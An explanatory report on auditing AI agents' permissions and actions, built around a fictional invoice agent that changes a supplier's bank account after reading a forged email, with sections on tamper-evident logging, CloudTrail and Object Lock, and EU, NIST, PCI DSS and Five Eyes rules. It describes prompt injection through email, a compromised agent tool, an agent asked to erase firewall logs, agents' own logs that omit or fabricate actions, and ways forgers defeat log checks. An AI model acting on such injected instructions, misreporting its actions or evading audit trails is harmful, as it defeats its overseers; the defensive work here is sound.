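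| Yes | No | No | The request never arrived, or the database rejected it |
| No | No | Yes | Something bypassed the gateway, or someone deleted its records |

The company could run this comparison every night and investigate any change that has no matching request. It also has to protect the stored records from deletion.

If no action can proceed without a record, a full disk in the logging system would stop the invoice agent. That is acceptable for edits to bank details, which can wait. For harmless requests such as reading an order, the company might let the gateway keep records in temporary storage for a few minutes. Dantuluri and Sundi's prototype took about 2.6 millionths of a second to check each request on a laptop, so the check should cause no noticeable delay, though network transmission and reliable storage would take longer.

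### Reconstructing the change on day 20

Staff begin with the changed account number and work backwards. Four records are enough to explain how it happened.

| Record | Time on day 20 | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | 09:12 | The invoice agent opened message M-88 in session 1934, correlation identifier C-655 |
| Permission log | 10:20 | An engineer gave the invoice agent the right to edit bank details, creating policy version 12, with no approval reference |
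| Gateway | 10:31:04 | The invoice agent asked to change supplier 310's account number in session 1941, request R-5213, C-655; allowed under policy version 12 |
| Supplier database | 10:31:05 | The gateway's account changed supplier 310's account number, request R-5213 |

The database entry identifies only the gateway. The entry's request identifier, R-5213, leads to the gateway's record. That record identifies the invoice agent, its session and its sponsor, and shows that no user was involved. The policy version in the record leads to the engineer's change in the permission log, and the correlation identifier leads to the email.

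A search by session identifier alone would not have found the email. The agent opened it in session 1934, where the system refused the agent's first attempt to edit the record. The agent succeeded in session 1941, after the engineer changed its permissions. The host software treated both sessions as part of the same task and gave them the same correlation identifier.

Searching for the correlation identifier, C-655, wouldn't have led to the engineer either. The engineer was fixing an error and wasn't part of the agent's task, so the permission log doesn't contain that identifier. Only the policy version links the engineer to the agent's action. A company that recorded only the agent's actions would know that the agent had changed the account number but not why the system had allowed it.

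To trace the new account number, staff can then calculate the keyed hash of the number in message M-88 and compare it with the hash in the gateway's record. If the two hashes match, the agent submitted the number in the email. Staff can also search for every other change to bank details under policy version 12 to find which suppliers to telephone before the next payment.

The four records show that the agent changed the account number, that an engineer made this possible, and that no approval was on file. They don't show who is responsible. Priya is listed as the sponsor, but when the agent used the permission, nobody had told her about it. The company needs to decide beforehand what sponsors and engineers are each responsible for, because a log can only identify the people involved.

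### What identity does not settle

AWS's list of fields includes the reason for each decision. The invoice agent could supply one, such as that it updated the record "to keep supplier details current", but the model generates this explanation too, and it may not describe what caused the action. Otsuka and colleagues point out that available identity technologies cannot verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the result of manipulation. The company should store the explanation as the agent's statement, separately from the facts the gateway observed.

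An experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Staff could copy the agent's inputs into a test system and run the agent there with and without the email. They would need to run each case several times, because the same model can respond differently to identical inputs. If the agent tried to change the account number in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none without it, the email almost certainly prompted the change. The test requires the same version of the agent, which is another reason to record the version and keep old ones.

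A valid credential also doesn't prove that the right program used it. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts SPIFFE, acknowledges that anyone who steals a workload's key can impersonate that workload until the key expires. In Dantuluri and Sundi's test of their own system, it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens but accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to. An attacker who did this with the invoice agent's token would appear in the log as the invoice agent, and every signature would be correct.

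Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, and the machine's address in each record may show that a request came from the wrong place. Neither helps if the attacker has taken over the machine where the agent runs and keeps requesting fresh credentials. SPIFFE relies on the company to isolate programs well enough that one cannot steal another's credentials. Before concluding that the agent made the change, staff should check whether the agent's machine was running session 1941 at 10:31 and whether anyone else had access to it.

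## What makes an audit trail immutable, and how is that checked?

The records from day 20 show how the invoice agent came to change a supplier's account number, as long as nobody has altered them since. Whoever forged the email would want to remove the evidence, and an employee who made a mistake might be tempted to. Vendors sell "immutable" logs as a safeguard, but the word can refer to any of three properties.

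| Property | How it works | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only access | Programs can add records but have no command to edit or delete them | An administrator who can change that rule or write directly to the disk |
| Write-once storage | The storage refuses changes and deletions until a set retention period ends | The storage provider, or anyone who can close the company's whole account |
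| Tamper evidence | A change leaves a mismatch that a check can find | Someone who can recalculate every hash and signature, if nobody outside holds a copy |

Append-only access and write-once storage prevent changes, whereas tamper evidence only reveals them. A company needs both prevention and detection. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting records. Preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. But write-once storage can't reveal that someone altered a record before storing it.

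### Linking records with hashes

Tamper evidence usually starts with a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hash of record n = SHA-256(record n ‖ hash of record n − 1)

The symbol ‖ means the program joins the two pieces of data. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

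The table shows a chain for four of the invoice agent's actions on day 20, with invented hashes of only four characters.

| Record | Action | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12, opened message M-88 | 0000 | 5be1 |
| 2 | 10:31, changed supplier 310's account number | 5be1 | c207 |
| 3 | 10:34, read supplier 288's record | c207 | 19fa |
| 4 | 10:35, drafted a payment to supplier 288 | 19fa | 8d3e |

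Suppose a forger rewrites record 2 so that the agent appears only to have read supplier 310's record. A checking program recalculates the hash:

```
record 2 now:        10:31, read supplier 310's record
previous hash:       5be1
stored hash:         c207
recalculated hash:   64b9    check fails
```

If the forger replaces c207 with 64b9, record 2 passes but record 3 fails, because the logging program calculated its hash from c207.

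A forger who controls the whole log can also recalculate records 3 and 4, so that the chain passes every check. The last hash changes from 8d3e to, say, e150, but nobody will notice unless they kept a copy of 8d3e. The forger could also cut records 2 to 4 off the end of the log, because record 1 alone is still a valid chain.

A keyed hash prevents anyone who lacks the secret key from recalculating the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on logs of ten records, 100 times each, and the check detected all 500 attempts. But the test left out the two hardest cases, a forger who has the key and the removal of the end of the log.

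The logging program can digitally sign the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Auditors can therefore check the log without holding a secret that would let them forge it. However, an attacker who takes over the logging machine may also get the private key. Even without the key, a forger can cut the log back to record 1 and present the genuine signature from 09:12.

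Keeping copies of the latest hash elsewhere solves both problems. If the gateway sends an outside auditor a record at 10:40 showing that the log has four records and ends in 8d3e, a log that ends in e150 or has only one record won't match the auditor's copy. Records written since the last copy are still exposed, so a company that sends copies every hour could lose up to an hour of reliable history.

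### Protecting records from before a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect the log on a machine that an attacker might capture and that only occasionally contacts a trusted one. Their method changes the key after every record:

1. The logging machine and the trusted machine share a starting key.
2. The logging machine adds a record to the hash chain and authenticates the new hash with the current key.
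3. It hashes that key to make the next one, then erases the old key.
4. The trusted machine later recreates all the keys from the starting key and checks the log.

An attacker who breaks in after record 3 finds only the key for record 4. Hashing works in one direction, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge earlier records. Security researchers call this property forward integrity. When the machine finishes a log, it writes a closing record and erases the final key. An attacker who removes the last few records can't create a valid closing record at the earlier point, so a check will reveal that the end is missing.

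After a break-in, though, the attacker can make the machine write false records, and the chain protects them just as well as true ones. If the trusted machine loses the starting key, nobody can verify the log, and anyone who steals a backup of the key can forge the log from the first record. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need their method, because it can send each record to the trusted machine immediately. The invented company's gateway should do that.

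### Checking one record among millions

To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor may have to process a large part of the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needed 3 kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For the four records above, with H as the hash function, the tree is:

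```
                root = H(ab ‖ cd)
               /                 \
        ab = H(a ‖ b)        cd = H(c ‖ d)
         /       \            /       \
        a         b          c         d
    record 1  record 2   record 3  record 4
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check record 2. The log supplies the record and two hashes, a and cd. The auditor hashes record 2 to get b, combines a with b to get ab, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the root, the record is in the log and nobody has changed it.

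Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof contains 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains all of an older one. Suppose the gateway adds records 5 and 6, whose combined hash is ef. The new root is H(old root ‖ ef), so the log only has to supply ef. The auditor combines ef with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four records haven't changed. Most log sizes need more hashes, but a log of one million records never needs more than 21.

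Certificate Transparency applies these proofs to the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Public logs list the certificates, so a website's owner can check whether an issuer gave somebody else a certificate for that site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes its tree as essentially Crosby and Wallach's. Before hashing, it also puts one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each combined hash, so that nobody can pass off a combined hash such as ab as a record.

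#### Two versions of one log

A dishonest log operator can still show different trees to different people. The company's auditor might see a log that includes the change to supplier 310, while Priya sees one that doesn't. Both versions pass their checks. Laurie and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't prevent this, so its users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses reduce the need for that trust. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a log's latest root only after checking that it is consistent with every root the witness signed before. One witness is enough to show that a log only grows. To rule out a second version, a reader requires signatures from a set number of witnesses, such as four out of five. Two conflicting versions could each collect four signatures only if at least three witnesses signed both.

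Witnesses don't look at a log's contents, so they would sign a log full of false records. They also need to be independent. Transparency.dev describes 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but one organisation, TrustFabric, backs the whole network.

Someone also has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach argue that if a log's operator knows nobody will check an event, the operator can tamper with that event undetected, so the log isn't tamper-evident.

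### A practical arrangement on AWS

A company that uses AWS can combine write-once storage and tamper evidence without writing its own cryptography:

1. Create a separate AWS account for logs, and give nobody who builds or runs agents administrative rights in it.
2. Send the CloudTrail logs from every other account to a storage bucket in the log account.
3. Turn on S3 Object Lock, AWS's write-once storage, in compliance mode.
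4. Turn on CloudTrail's log file validation.
5. Run the validation command every day, and send failures to someone outside the agents' team.
6. Store the gateway's own records in the same account, with their own hash chain.

The gateway's records need their own chain because CloudTrail validates only its own files. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, CloudTrail also doesn't log data events, which cover operations on the data inside a resource, unless someone turns them on. Without them, CloudTrail might not record which stored invoices the agent opened.

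In compliance mode, the stronger of Object Lock's two modes, nobody can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who normally has complete control of an account. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* gives one exception, deleting the entire account, so the company should restrict who can close the log account.

Governance mode lets people with a special permission override the lock. AWS's web console requests the override automatically, so these people can delete locked files there. Governance mode is useful mainly for testing a retention period before the company commits to it.

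Object Lock protects each version of a file, but it doesn't stop someone from adding a newer version or a marker that makes the file look deleted. An investigator who finds a record missing should list all the versions.

When CloudTrail log file validation is on, AWS writes a digest file every hour that lists that hour's log files and their hashes. AWS signs each digest, which also includes the signature of the previous one. The customer's administrators don't have AWS's private key, so they can't re-sign an altered chain, but anyone who relies on the digests has to trust AWS. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, turning the feature on produces the digests but doesn't check the logs against them.

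The validation command starts with the newest digest, verifies its signature, checks each log file it lists and then moves to the previous digest. The summary at the end of the output can mislead. In an example from AWS, one of 23 digests failed, so the command couldn't check that digest's log files, but the summary still reported "63/63 log files valid". The command also ignores any file that no digest lists, so a planted fake log file would cause no error. Investigators should therefore use only files that the detailed output marks as valid.

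#### Delays and gaps

The table draws on AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* and AWS's *View your log files*.

| Situation | What happens | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Logs arrive about 5 minutes after a request on average, with no guarantee, and digests arrive hourly | Wait before concluding that a record is missing |
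| A quiet hour | AWS delivers a signed digest that lists no files | Treat it as evidence that no log files arrived |
| The bucket is unreachable | AWS tries to redeliver log files for 30 days | Send an alert for every delivery error |
| Digests arrive late | The chain may look broken for a time | Repeat the check before investigating |
| Someone turns validation off | AWS never creates digests for log files delivered in that period | Treat those files as unverified |
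| Someone stops logging | AWS sends a final digest that covers events up to the stop | Alert at once, and look for other records of that period |

The last case is the most dangerous. If an attacker stopped logging at 10:25 on day 20 and restarted it at 10:40, the log would show the interruption but not what happened during it. An organisation policy could prevent anyone in the agents' accounts from stopping CloudTrail.

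### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a more elaborate design made for agents. The paper assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's machine and then tries to edit, delete or reorder earlier records, or to show different people different versions. The system doesn't guarantee that every action is recorded, or that false records are kept out after the attack.

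Their recorder sits between the agent and its tools. It converts each action into a standard format, so that the same action always produces the same hash, and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root, M, with the previous published value:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder publishes each R on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If someone deletes a whole batch of records, the next published value no longer matches.

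The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They repeated each kind of tampering under different layers of protection.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
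| Creating a rival version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not reveal when the final record had been edited or deleted, because no later record contained its hash. Merkle trees revealed those changes because the recorder had stored the final record's hash when it closed the batch. If a forger also rewrote the stored hashes, creating a rival version, the check detected it only with the published values.

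The test produced no false alarms. Each rate comes from a single run and follows from how hashes work, so the test mainly shows that the software behaves as designed.

The protection adds only about 27 microseconds (millionths of a second) to the median time for recording an event, raising it from 20.3 for a plain log to 47.6. The paper's abstract gives about 48 microseconds as the added delay, but that is the total. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and prepare a ledger entry. A live system could submit that entry in the background.

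Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. More detailed fields accounted for 204 of the extra bytes, and tamper protection for only 36. At 512 bytes each, 10,000 actions a day would take up about 5 megabytes. Nearly all the events were synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

The cost of publishing depends heavily on the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the work of publishing on a test network, then assumed prices for Ethereum and for a cheaper network built on top of it. The table gives their cost estimates for 100,000 events at one event per second.

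| Events per published value | Longest unprotected period | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

### Public ledger or simpler witness?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public ledger is worth using when two organisations are in dispute and haven't agreed beforehand on anyone to trust. They consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, and say a cheaper service may be better where the parties already share an auditor. They didn't test any alternative to a ledger. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes a blockchain but says timestamping services and transparency logs may offer similar properties if people accept different trust assumptions.

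| Where the company sends its latest hash | Whom a verifier has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor | The auditor | The other side in a dispute may not accept the auditor |
| A timestamping service | The service | The company could get timestamps for two versions |
| Several witnesses | Enough of them not to collude | The log has to use a format they support |
| A public ledger | The network to stay available and keep its history | Fees, and nobody can remove a mistaken entry |

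A ledger still requires some prior arrangement. The verifier has to know which ledger account belongs to the company, so the company must publish that somewhere else. The ledger also holds only hashes, so if the company loses the records or refuses to disclose them, the verifier can confirm that a log existed but can't see what was in it. A dishonest company could also delay publishing while it rewrites recent records, unless someone outside watches for late entries.

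The invoice company probably doesn't need a ledger. For its own investigations, it can use the AWS arrangement and send the gateway's latest hash to its auditor every hour. For disputes with suppliers, it could adapt an idea from Schneier and Kelsey, whose logging machines record each other's latest hashes. If the company and a supplier included their latest hashes in every message they exchanged, neither could later rewrite its log without contradicting the hashes the other had saved.

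The company also has to plan for outside services that close. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced in August 2025 that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, would shut down its older logs in February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs a newer type of log. A company that keeps its audit trail for seven years should save its own copies of every signed root and proof.

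### Records that nobody wrote

A log can pass every test described so far and still omit the action that matters. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Two versions of day 20 illustrate the argument. In one, the agent changes no bank details. In the other, it changes supplier 310's account number through a route that the log doesn't cover. The log is identical in both, so no check of its hashes or signatures can tell them apart.

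In an experiment that Zhao reports from *Hearsay* (2026), researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while comparison with a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small, so a method that missed one case in ten would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 28.

The outside log in *Hearsay* records every request the agent's software sends to the language model and every reply. A separate process writes the log, links its records with hashes and gets a public timestamp for the latest one. A program then looks for events missing from the agent's own log, which are omissions, and events that appear only there, which are fabrications or rewrites. The comparison needs to be automatic, because people who received both logs were no better at judging the agent's record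 than people who had only one. The outside log can't show that what the agent wrote to the model was true.

Zhao distinguishes disproving a claim from confirming it. Suppose the company claims that someone approved every change to bank details. The change to supplier 310 disproves the claim if a complete approval log contains no approval for it, even when other records are missing. To confirm the claim, auditors need an approval for each change and an independent record that would have captured every change, such as the supplier database's own log. If they lack either, they should report that they can't decide and name the missing record.

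### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

Some of the company's suppliers are self-employed, so the audit trail contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some circumstances require a company to erase data about them. But in compliance mode, the company can't delete the locked files until their retention period ends.

Shorter retention reduces the conflict. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and only compliance logs for years. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a log's operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. This could work for a log outside locked storage, but not for files under Object Lock.

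The company can also filter out personal data before writing the record. But if the filter misses a name, the name stays in locked storage for years, and if it removes too much, investigators can't recover the evidence. Holding records for a day to check the filter would catch some mistakes, but would also give a forger time to alter them. *Mandato* (2026) instead stores hashes of sensitive values, the compromise described earlier for account numbers.

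When investigators may need the data itself, the company can encrypt it and destroy the key later:

1. Create a separate random key for each supplier.
2. Encrypt that supplier's personal data before writing it to the log.
3. Calculate the record's hash from the encrypted data.
4. Keep the keys outside write-once storage.
5. After a valid request for erasure, destroy the supplier's key and every backup of it.

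The encrypted data stays in the log and the hash chain still passes its checks, but nobody can read the data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also deletes the encrypted data, keeping the rest of each row so that the chain stays valid. This requires storing the encrypted data somewhere that allows deletion.

The way data is encrypted and hashed can undermine the erasure. Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recalculate an event's key after it is deleted. Destroying the batch key would make all 100 events unreadable unless the company first protected the other 99 with new keys. The recorder also hashes the original data, so someone might still guess a short account number from its hash after the key is gone. Schneier and Kelsey avoided this by hashing the encrypted data, as in step 3.

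Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the company keeps records, and on whether the unencrypted details still identify a person. An entry that shows a payment to supplier 310 every Friday may identify someone even without a name.

Destroying keys also gives an insider a way to destroy evidence. Someone who wanted to hide the day-20 change could send a false erasure request for supplier 310, and the account number would become unreadable while every check still passed. The company should require two people to approve destroying a key, record each destruction in the locked log, and refuse requests while an investigation involves the supplier. It also needs to back up each key until the key is deliberately destroyed, because losing one by accident has the same effect.

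## What do laws, standards and security agencies require?

The laws and contractual standards covered here don't mention AI agents, so an organisation has to work out which of their general terms apply to reviewing an agent's permissions and keeping its logs. The official documents that discuss agents in detail are advice that organisations can choose to follow.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. The Act has no separate category for agents. *EU AI Act FAQ*, a summary of questions and answers about the law, quotes the view that the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent is therefore high-risk only if its intended use makes it so or if it is part of a regulated product.

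Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises its eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The invoice agent works in none of these, so the logging duties don't apply to it.

That could change if the agent's purpose changed. Suppose a manager rewrites the agent's instructions so that it also ranks staff by how often their purchase orders fail to match an invoice. The agent would now be evaluating workers, which Annex III lists under employment. It could do this with the permissions Priya approved on day 0, so a permission alert would not warn the company that its legal position had changed.

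The Act exempts some systems that fall within these areas but don't materially affect decisions. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft treats the exemption as narrow and requires companies to document their use of it. It also assesses connected agents as one system, so the company couldn't avoid the rules by having the invoice agent count the mismatches and a second agent rank the staff. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

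#### What must the logs contain?

Article 12 is a rule about design. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 12*. The full text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, requires logs of events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification";
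- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new permission might qualify. If the invoice agent were high-risk, the company would have good reason to log the change the engineer made on day 20 as well as the agent's actions.

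Article 12 sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance page, *Record-Keeping*, mistakenly presents this list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

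The article doesn't mention tamper evidence, delegation chains or sponsors. A log could therefore meet the article's wording and still be too weak as evidence to settle a dispute about who changed a bank account number.

#### How long must a company keep them?

Article 19 covers providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it into service under their own name. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, they must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change that period. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system.

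The invented company built its agent and runs it, so it would have both duties if the agent became high-risk. AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days, which would then be too short for any log these articles cover. If a company rents an agent, the vendor may control the logs, so the company should secure access to them in the contract.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

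Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies a grace period for existing systems. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company that keeps adding tools to an agent may lose that exemption.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more pressing for a company listed on a US stock exchange, because it already requires management to assess controls over financial reporting every year. The Act doesn't require access reviews or mention agents, but an agent that can both change bank details and draft payments is an obvious weakness in those controls.

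### NIST's catalogue of controls

US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Contractors may have to apply them under their contracts, and other companies can adopt them. The catalogue's terms are broad enough to include AI agents, though it doesn't name them. The table quotes the key words of four controls from Revision 5, which NIST published in 2020.

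| Control | Requirement | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, part j: account review | "Review accounts for compliance with account management requirements" | How often |
| AC-6(7): privilege review | Review privileges "to validate the need for such privileges", and reassign or remove them if necessary | How often, and for which roles or classes of user |
| AU-9: log protection | Protect audit information and logging tools from "unauthorized access, modification, and deletion", and send an alert when any of these occurs | Who receives the alert |
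| AU-10: non-repudiation | Provide "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action | Which actions |

AC-2 requires a check that an account follows the organisation's rules, while AC-6(7) requires a check that its holder still needs each privilege. The invoice agent's access to purchase orders would pass the first check, because Priya approved it, but fail the second once order-matching moved to another system.

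The catalogue lets each agency set the interval between reviews, so yearly reviews satisfy the wording as fully as monthly ones. Another control, AU-11, lets each organisation decide how long to keep its audit records.

NIST's baselines require agencies to apply two of the four controls, AC-2 and AU-9, to every system. They require AC-6(7) only for systems of moderate or high impact, and AU-10 only for those of high impact. The high-impact baseline also requires cryptographic protection for logs. Write-once storage is in the catalogue, but no baseline requires it.

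AU-10 fits an agent that acts for a named user, because the control covers processes acting on an individual's behalf. It fits the midnight run less well, because no individual asked for that work. Available technology also can't provide "irrefutable" evidence, since a thief with the agent's credential can produce records with valid signatures.

### Payment-card rules

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules from the major card companies, not a law. Businesses accept it through their contracts with banks and payment processors. It covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect its security.

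The invoice agent pays suppliers by bank transfer, so the standard doesn't apply to it. If an engineer gave the agent access to the system that takes customers' card payments, it would. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, doesn't mention AI agents but has separate rules for two kinds of account:

- **User accounts.** Requirement 7.2.4 calls for a review "at least once every six months" to check that access still suits each person's job.
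- **Application and system accounts.** Requirement 7.2.5.1 calls for a periodic review of whether access still suits the account's function. The company sets the interval through a documented risk analysis.

In both cases the company must correct inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. An agent with its own identity fits best in the second group. Its reviews could be more or less frequent than an employee's, depending on the risk analysis. If an agent borrows a clerk's login, the reviewer would cover it only as part of the clerk's access and would check whether that access suits the clerk's job.

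The standard's logging rules are more specific than the EU's. Logs must capture any increase in privileges, so they would include a grant like the engineer's on day 20. The company must also use software that raises an alert if someone alters existing log data. It must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint advice about AI agents. The advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is not legally binding, but it deals with permission drift more directly than any of the binding texts.

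One of its scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every entry carries the agent's trusted identity.

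The agencies' advice on permissions and records includes the following:

- Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them regularly for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration.
- Keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that are missing from it.
- Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.
- Control delegation with expiry times and "recorded grant chains", which show who passed access to whom.
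- Run agents where they have no write access to logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

The ban on agents changing their own privileges would not have stopped the new permission on day 20, because an engineer granted it. An audit of privilege changes would have found it, but the agencies say only that audits should be regular. They don't suggest an interval or say how long to keep the logs.

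The wording on delegation is also ambiguous. It prohibits "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains", which could mean an agent may delegate without approval if the grant expires and someone records it. A company would be safer requiring approval as well.

Another scenario shows why agents shouldn't be able to write to logs. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. A gateway that writes the audit trail outside the agent's reach would protect the record of that request.

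#### Is the invoice agent low-risk?

The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The invoice agent reads suppliers' bank details and drafts payments, so it doesn't qualify even with the five permissions Priya approved. To follow the advice strictly, the company would have to limit the agent to something like matching invoices with orders, and have staff draft the payments.

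Other parts of the guidance assume that some agents will do riskier work. They call for human approval before high-impact actions and just-in-time credentials when an agent needs special privileges. The agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access in stages. The invented company could reasonably cite the guidance if staff approve every payment, but it couldn't claim to follow the advice to start with low-risk tasks. The guidance supports its recommendations with scenarios, not measurements, so it isn't evidence of how well the controls work.

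### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is working on two projects that could eventually give agencies and companies more specific instructions. One is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular type of system and, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, can fill in values the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could therefore specify how often to review an agent's privileges.

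No SP 800-53 control overlay for AI agents exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The page has an annotated outline only for predictive AI. The project's new name follows a September 2026 executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

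The other project concerns agents' identities and began with the February 2026 concept paper. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation. The paper imposes no duties. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing.

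NIST has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. According to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST is still collecting feedback and has not yet produced a draft project description. It plans to produce a practice guide with working examples. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help the invented company deal with a supplier's agent.

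Two blog posts have followed the concept paper. The first, NIST's *Back to the Future*, warns that people who approve requests by reflex undermine the accountability their approval was meant to provide. An approval in the log might prove that Priya clicked "allow", but not that she understood the request. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), was published on 27 October 2026 and discusses the design of identity systems for agents.

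NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The invoice agent's edit to the supplier's account number wouldn't count, because the agent was acting on an attacker's forged email.

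### The requirements side by side

| Source | Legal force | Review duty | Logging duty | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None for permissions in these articles | Automatic logs of relevant events | At least six months |
| SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies; by contract or choice elsewhere | Accounts and privileges, at intervals the organisation sets | Protect logs; for high-impact systems, also prove who took chosen actions | Set by the organisation |
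| PCI DSS | Contract | User accounts every six months; application and system accounts at intervals based on risk | Record increases in privileges and detect changes to logs | At least 12 months |
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Regular audits for drift | Log privilege changes and deny agents write access to logs | No period given |
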